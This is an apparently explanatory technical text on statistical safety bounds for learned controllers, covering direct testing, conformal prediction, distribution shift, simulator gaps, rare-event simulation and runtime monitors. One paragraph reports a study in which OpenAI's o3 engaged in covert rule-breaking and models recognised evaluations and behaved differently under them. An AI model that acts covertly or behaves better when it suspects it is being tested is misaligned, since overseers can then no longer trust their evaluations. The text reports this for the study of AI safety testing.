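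*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses calibrated errors during training. One neural network learns the system's dynamics and another learns to approximate the conformal intervals, so that the training algorithm can reward the controller for being provably safe as well as for doing its task. The rank argument doesn't apply to these approximate intervals, so a guarantee for the finished controller needs calibration data that match the runs it produces.

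### Compared with direct testing

The table compares the methods for the claim that a lander crashes in at most 1 per cent of episodes. The figure for interval MDPs assumes 1,100 states, an even spread of visits, episodes of about 200 steps and no crashes in the data.

| Method | Main assumption | Episodes needed | Further claims without new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | Independent runs from the test distribution | 299 without a crash | Other requirements, checked on the recordings |
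| Interval MDP | Known, Markovian states | About a million | Other requirements, starting states and controllers that use the same states and actions |
| MOSAIC | Exact equations and fault probabilities | None | Anything the equations cover, after a new computation |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable runs | 99 on average, 299 with 95% confidence | Other requirements on the predicted states |

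Direct testing is the best choice for checking one controller against one requirement under one test distribution, unless exact equations are available. It needs the fewest assumptions, and no other method that uses runs can make the same claim from fewer runs.

The ability to check new requirements later is a weaker reason to use a model than it may seem, because a program can check them on the old runs if the tester has stored complete recordings. But checking 100 requirements this way needs the same kind of correction as comparing controllers in 100 clusters. If all the ranges in an interval MDP are correct, the MDP is correct for every requirement on its states at once. The same is true of conformal margins around a whole predicted flight, as in the looser version of the F-16 experiment.

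New conditions are a better reason to use a model. In the example of the 1,000 flights, suppose stronger winds on the approach to a new landing site will send half of all flights into the fast descent. If the wind doesn't affect the descent itself, the ranges for the two descents still hold, and the crash probability is at most $0.5\times 0.022+0.5\times 0.162$, or 9.2 per cent. The 3.8 per cent from direct testing doesn't apply to the new site. But the tester has to know that the descents are unaffected, and can't learn this from the old recordings.

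A model can also reduce the number of runs needed when a failure requires several steps. Suppose a crash happens only after three faults in a row, and each fault follows the one before in about 1 per cent of cases. If the tester can start the simulator at each stage and sees 10 faults in 1,000 trials at every stage, the upper limits are about 1.9 per cent each, with 95 per cent confidence that all three hold. Multiplying these limits bounds the crash probability at about 7 in a million after 3,000 short trials. Direct testing would need more than 400,000 full episodes without a crash to establish the same bound. The multiplication is valid only if the chance of the next fault doesn't depend on how the system reached the current stage. If the same gust tends to cause all three faults, the true probability could be hundreds of times higher than the bound.

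## From testing to use: assumptions and rare failures

A bound from test runs applies to a controller in use only if the runs are independent, the controller stays the same, the tester notices the failures, and the test conditions match those of use. The test results alone can't confirm these assumptions, so each needs its own evidence. Even if they all hold, some failures are too rare to detect reliably with any practical number of tests.

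### Episodes that share a cause

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 lander episodes in ten sessions of 300, and the software draws one wind pattern per session. In 5 per cent of wind patterns the controller always crashes, and in the others it never does. The failure probability is 5 per cent, but there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten sessions avoid the bad patterns. If they do, a tester who treats the 3,000 landings as independent will claim a failure probability below 0.1 per cent, which is fifty times too low. Only the ten wind draws are independent, and ten successes give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure probability.

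The lander simulator itself once had a fault of this kind. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for the simulator, the wind at time step $t$ is proportional to

$$\tanh\big(\sin(2k(t+C))+\sin(\pi k(t+C))\big),$$

where $k$ is 0.01 and $C$ is a random offset. Before version 3, a reset did not redraw $C$, so the wind in one episode was related to the wind in the episode before. Version 3 redraws it at every reset, explicitly to make consecutive episodes independent. It also fixes a second fault, in which a reset did not completely delete the old simulated world. Wind is off by default, so the first fault affected only testers who had switched it on.

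In a simulator, the tester can start every episode in a fresh process with a new random seed. This isn't possible with a physical robot or a test site, so the tester should count robots, sites or sessions there instead of episodes. If failures occur, comparing sessions can reveal a shared cause. For example, if ten failures were independent and spread over ten equal sessions by chance, the probability that all of them fell in a single session would be one in a billion. A test without failures supports the strongest claim, but it can't reveal a shared cause in this way.

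### A controller that changes

The bound applies only to the tested network. If the developers retrain it, even to correct a single crash, the new network may fail in situations that the old one handled. The tester then has to repeat the tests or compare the new version with a fixed reference, as described earlier.

Engineers have tried to use reliability growth models to carry evidence from one version of a program to the next. These models fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove faults one by one, then extrapolate the curve. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply such a model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six corrections. According to the fitted curve, the program would need 23 corrections to be reliable enough for flight control, and finding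 the last of the 23 faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. The extrapolation also depends on corrections continuing to improve the program at the same pace, which is even less certain when the correction is a new round of training.

The hardware can change while the network stays the same. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested neural networks that steer a small electric car. They recharged the battery whenever its voltage fell below 11.8 volts, because the car drove worse at lower voltages. This is sound practice for an experiment, but a safety bound from such tests would apply only to a car with a charged battery. To extend the bound to low voltages, the tester would have to include them in the test distribution.

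### Failures that the tester doesn't see

Gymnasium ends a lander episode when the craft's body touches the moon, when the craft leaves the side of the screen, or when it comes to rest. A program that checks only whether the body touched the ground will count a craft that drifted off the screen as safe. If 8 of 1,000 flights drift off the screen and the rest land, the program reports no failures and an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. Counting the eight as failures raises the bound to 1.4 per cent.

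On physical systems, the detector may also be a learned component. The small car has no sensor for its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from the camera images. The average error was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. This is accurate enough for most purposes, but a wheel could cross the edge of the track undetected.

A tester can measure a detector's reliability by provoking failures, for instance with steered flights, and having people confirm them. If the detector catches all of 59 confirmed crashes, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than 95 per cent of such crashes. The tester then divides the bound on detected failures by 0.95 to bound all failures, with 90 per cent confidence. This works only if provoked crashes are no easier to detect than the ones that occur in use.

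Some failures happen after the test has ended. The lander simulator has infinite fuel, so a controller that hovers until the time limit never crashes there, while a real craft would eventually run out and fall. Muškardin's tests avoid this problem by counting a timeout as a failure. More generally, a bound for 200 steps doesn't extend to 2,000 steps. If the risk per step were constant, a 0.1 per cent risk of failure over 200 steps would become about 1 per cent over 2,000. But a small drift that builds up over time may cause no failures in the first 200 steps and many afterwards.

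### When use differs from the tests

A tester who knows the operational distribution can reweight the test results to match it. Often the tester knows only roughly how far apart the two distributions are. With $P(x)$ for use, $Q(x)$ for the tests and $f(x)$ for the chance of failure, as in importance weighting,

$$p_{\text{use}}-p_{\text{test}}=\sum_x \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)f(x)\;\le\sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)}\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)=d(P,Q).$$

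The inequality holds because $f(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the left-hand sum is largest when the controller always fails in the conditions that are more common in use and never fails in the others. The right-hand sum is the total variation distance, which also measured the one-step error of a learned automaton. The result is

$$p_{\text{use}}\le p_{\text{test}}+d(P,Q).$$

Suppose a lander has passed 2,995 tests, so its probability of crashing under the test distribution, $p_{\text{test}}$, is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In use, 2 per cent of flights meet wind from a direction that never occurred in the tests, and the other 98 per cent follow the test distribution. The distance between the test and use distributions is then 2 per cent, and the bound on the probability of crashing in use, $p_{\text{use}}$, rises to 2.1 per cent. More tests from the old distribution could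 not bring the bound below 2 per cent, because the controller may crash every time the wind blows from the new direction.

The distance can be large even when the shift looks harmless. If the random push at the start of a flight is normally distributed, and its average differs between testing and use by a tenth of a standard deviation, $d$ is about 4 per cent. To keep $d$ at 0.1 per cent, the averages would have to agree to within 1/400 of a standard deviation.

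For that particular shift, the bound is much higher than necessary. If the tester knows that only the push differs and knows its distribution in both testing and use, the worst case by the Neyman–Pearson lemma is a controller that fails only for the most extreme pushes in the direction of the shift. Its failure probability would rise only from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent. The total variation bound is higher because it covers every shift of the same size, including those that create entirely new situations.

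Ratios are often more useful than differences for small failure probabilities. If no condition is more than twice as common in use as in the tests, $p_{\text{use}}$ is at most $2p_{\text{test}}$. Suppose gusty flights make up 10 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of use, with nothing else changed. The total variation bound is then 10.1 per cent, but the ratio bound is 0.2 per cent. A change in how often familiar conditions occur therefore has a limited effect on a safety claim. A condition that the tests never included is a more serious threat, because the ratio is then infinite and gives no useful bound.

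Showing that such conditions are rare also takes data. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one flight in 1,000 starts in an unfamiliar condition, the tester needs 2,995 starts from actual use, all of them familiar. Recording starting conditions takes less work than running tests and can continue during use. But the tester has to know which conditions to record. If the log leaves out temperature, for example, the tester can't tell from it that all the tests took place on warm days.

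### From the simulator to a physical car

Simulators make thousands of test runs practical, but their physics is only approximate. For example, Gymnasium's documentation lists a bug in the lander simulator that moves the side thrusters along the craft as it tilts, so the force with which they turn the craft depends on its angle. Learning the automaton from a simulator has the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues propose putting L∗'s queries to high-fidelity simulators, but the resulting automaton describes the simulator's behavior, which may differ from the real vehicle's.

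Stocco and colleagues directly measured the gap between simulated and physical testing. They built a simulated copy of their one-sixteenth-scale car and its 11-metre track, matching the camera, steering and speed. They trained three network designs on 30 laps of human driving in each environment. All six resulting networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

Next, they disturbed the camera images during driving with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each, and with adversarial patterns designed to mislead a particular network. They tested each combination of network and disturbance for one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track. A severity score recorded whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early this happened.

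| | Corrupted images | Adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 285 | 36 |
| Same severity in both | 165 | 20 |
| Worse in the simulator | 44 | 16 |
| Worse on the physical car | 76 | 0 |

A simulator can give about the right average failure rate and still be wrong about which conditions are dangerous. The overall failure rates for corrupted images were close, with 197 failures in the simulator and 206 on the physical car. But the physical car failed in 25 of 86 combinations in which the simulated car completed the lap, and in 21 of those 25 it left the track without recovering. The disturbances were chosen to cause trouble, so 25 in 86 is not an estimate of how often a simulated pass is wrong in ordinary driving.

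The experiment probably overstates the simulator's error. The simulated and physical cars used separately trained networks, which might have behaved differently even on the same track. Each combination also ran only once per environment, and even two physical laps with the same combination might sometimes have disagreed.

Stocco and colleagues suggest reducing physical testing by physically repeating only the simulated passes in which the network's predictions were most uncertain. Repeating the more uncertain half would have found 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours. This is a good way to find faults, but a tester making a safety claim can't count the skipped tests as passes, because 4 of the 44 skipped combinations would have failed.

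A bound can include the gap explicitly. If the tester runs each sampled condition in both environments, every physical failure follows either a simulated failure or a simulated pass, and therefore

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+p_{\text{gap}},$$

where $p_{\text{gap}}$ is the probability that a condition leads to a pass in the simulator and a failure in reality. Showing that $p_{\text{gap}}$ is below 1 per cent takes 299 physical runs without such a disagreement. But if the simulated runs all pass as well, the same 299 physical runs already show that $p_{\text{real}}$ is below 1 per cent, without the simulator. Simulation saves physical runs in such a claim only if the tester has some other reason to believe that the gap is small.

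Some AI systems can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Training OpenAI's o3 model against covert rule-breaking reduced this behaviour from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test runs. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation, and the experiments gave causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. This breaks the premise that test conditions match use. If some cue is present in every test and never in use, the total variation distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The problem concerns general AI agents that can reason about their situation. A lander controller that receives eight numbers and was trained only to land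 has no comparable ability.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software for systems such as aircraft controls, where the permitted failure probability can be as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs on average for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the requirement takes about three times as much testing, or some 30 billion hours without a failure.

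In simulation, 10,000 processors, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could complete 30 billion hours of testing in about four months. But to apply the result to real flights, the tester must also show that the simulator misses a real failure less than about once in a billion flights, and measuring that would take billions of real flights.

Another possible solution is redundancy, in which three teams write separate programs and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Confirming independence for very reliable programs is no easier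 than the original problem. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures would coincide about once in ten billion hours. The true rate could be a thousand times higher, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) make the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

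Robotaxis have since driven almost the first of these distances, 275 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the American company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal records include a death from September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another vehicle then hit him. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

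Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. By the same formula, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The American car insurers' research institute studied 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. The earlier premises still matter because a good average doesn't guarantee a good result in each city. Waymo's overall crash rate was lower than that of human drivers, but in Austin it was 4 per cent higher. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the institute's president as warning that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

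*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Its author and colleagues start from the confidence engineers had before the car went into operation and calculate how much safe driving adds to it. Their later work allows for changes to the car or its use. This approach is more realistic, but as the message concedes, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. If engineers are unsure whether a controller fails once in a million episodes or once in a billion, 3,000 successful episodes raise the odds of the lower rate by only 0.3 per cent.

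These results still leave room for measuring software reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. For a learned controller, simulator testing can easily establish a limit of one failure in 1,000 episodes, but no physical test programme could establish a limit of one in a billion.

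### Making rare failures happen more often

Rare-event simulation needs fewer runs than direct simulation because it makes failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate for that change. If a lander crashes once in a million flights, direct simulation needs about 100 million flights to estimate the crash probability with a standard error of 10 per cent of the true value.

Importance splitting breaks the path to a crash into stages. The tester might define five increasing angles of tilt, with the crash as a sixth level, so that about one in ten flights reaches the first angle and about one in ten of the flights that reach each level goes on to the next. In the first stage, the tester runs a few thousand flights and saves the complete state of the simulator each time a flight passes the first angle. The second stage starts flights from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random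 gusts, and runs them until they pass the second angle or end safely. After six stages, the tester multiplies the six observed shares to estimate the probability of a crash. If the chance of reaching the next level is about the same from every saved state, 5,400 flights per stage, or 32,400 partial flights in total, are enough for the 10 per cent standard error.

Splitting avoids the independence assumption behind the earlier example of three faults in a row, because each new flight continues from a state that an earlier flight reached. But it requires a simulator that can save and restore its full state, including the wind.

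The choice of levels can still hide a failure. Suppose an engine also jams in one flight in 100,000, causing an upright craft to crash at once. The true crash probability is then eleven in a million. But there is a more than 70 per cent chance that none of the 32,400 flights includes such a crash, in which case the tester will report about one in a million.

Importance sampling changes the random disturbances and weights each result by $P(x)/Q(x)$, as described earlier for starting conditions. If gust strength follows a standard normal distribution and the lander crashes whenever a gust from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, about one flight in a million crashes. If the tester instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred at 4.75, half the simulated flights crash, and about 540 flights give the same precision as 100 million ordinary ones.

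If the lander also crashes in gusts from the right above 4 standard deviations, the true crash probability is about 33 in a million. The new distribution, called the proposal, produces such a gust about once in $10^{18}$ flights. The tester will see none, estimate a crash probability of one in a million, and calculate a small standard error. Drawing a tenth of the gusts from the ordinary distribution limits the weights to 10, but the chance that 540 flights then include a strong gust from the right is only about 0.2 per cent.

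The savings therefore come from knowing how the controller fails. A learned automaton could supply that knowledge by suggesting levels for splitting or a proposal distribution for importance sampling. If the automaton is inaccurate, a single estimate of the failure probability may be far too low. As with stratified testing, a tester who must allow for unknown kinds of failure can't do better than the zero-failure formula.

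### A two-step route to a guarantee

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe that "existing works cannot actually achieve provable guarantees". They argue that formal verification methods can't handle networks with many millions of neurons, and that the usual measures of test coverage are only weakly related to the number of faults found. They consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that failures never occur, and aim for a statistical guarantee instead.

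In their proposal, engineers first analyse and test the complete system, then examine the learned components in detail. A formal method carries statistical guarantees from the components to the system. For a component such as an image classifier, they add a monitor that checks every input while the system runs. The monitor groups recorded data into boxes according to features that the network computes, and marks each box as good or bad depending on whether the network was right about the data in it. It accepts the network's decisions on inputs that fall in good boxes and rejects those on inputs in bad ones.

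The component's guarantee also has two parts. One bounds the probability of an error within each box, and the other bounds the probability that a future input falls outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two for future work and report no experiments.

For boxes fixed in advance, the combination is not difficult. If box $b$ receives a share $w_b$ of inputs and has an error probability of at most $\varepsilon_b$, and at most a share $u$ falls outside the boxes, the total error probability is at most

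$$\sum_b w_b\,\varepsilon_b+u.$$

This is the stratified bound again, with the permitted chance of error divided among the boxes. With 100 boxes and a limit of 1 per cent in each, the tester needs 758 correct decisions per box, or 75,800 in total. Supporting the same limit for the average input takes only 299 correct decisions drawn directly from operation, but the bounds for separate boxes also show where the component is reliable. The tester has to build the boxes from one set of data and compute the bounds from another, for the same reason as with a learned automaton.

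Extending a guarantee from the component to the whole system is harder. A controller that makes 200 decisions per episode, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, would make at least one mistake in 87 per cent of episodes if the mistakes were independent. Most of these mistakes may be harmless, or several may occur together and cause a crash. Bensalem and colleagues recognise that failures can be correlated and suggest different kinds of specification for such cases, but they don't derive a bound for the whole system. Testing complete episodes directly measures the combined effect of the mistakes.

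The claim that existing methods can't give provable guarantees is therefore too broad. Bensalem and colleagues want to guarantee an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ under the operational distribution. This guarantee has the same form as the zero-failure bound, which holds for a network of any size. Direct testing doesn't ensure that its runs come from the operational distribution, but their proposal also depends on having such runs.

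The monitor could help to check whether inputs in use have the same distribution as the test inputs. If 0.5 per cent of test inputs but 5 per cent of inputs in use fall outside the boxes, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 4.5 per cent, and the old bound no longer applies unchanged. Equal shares would not show that the distance is small, because inputs can change and still fall inside the same boxes.
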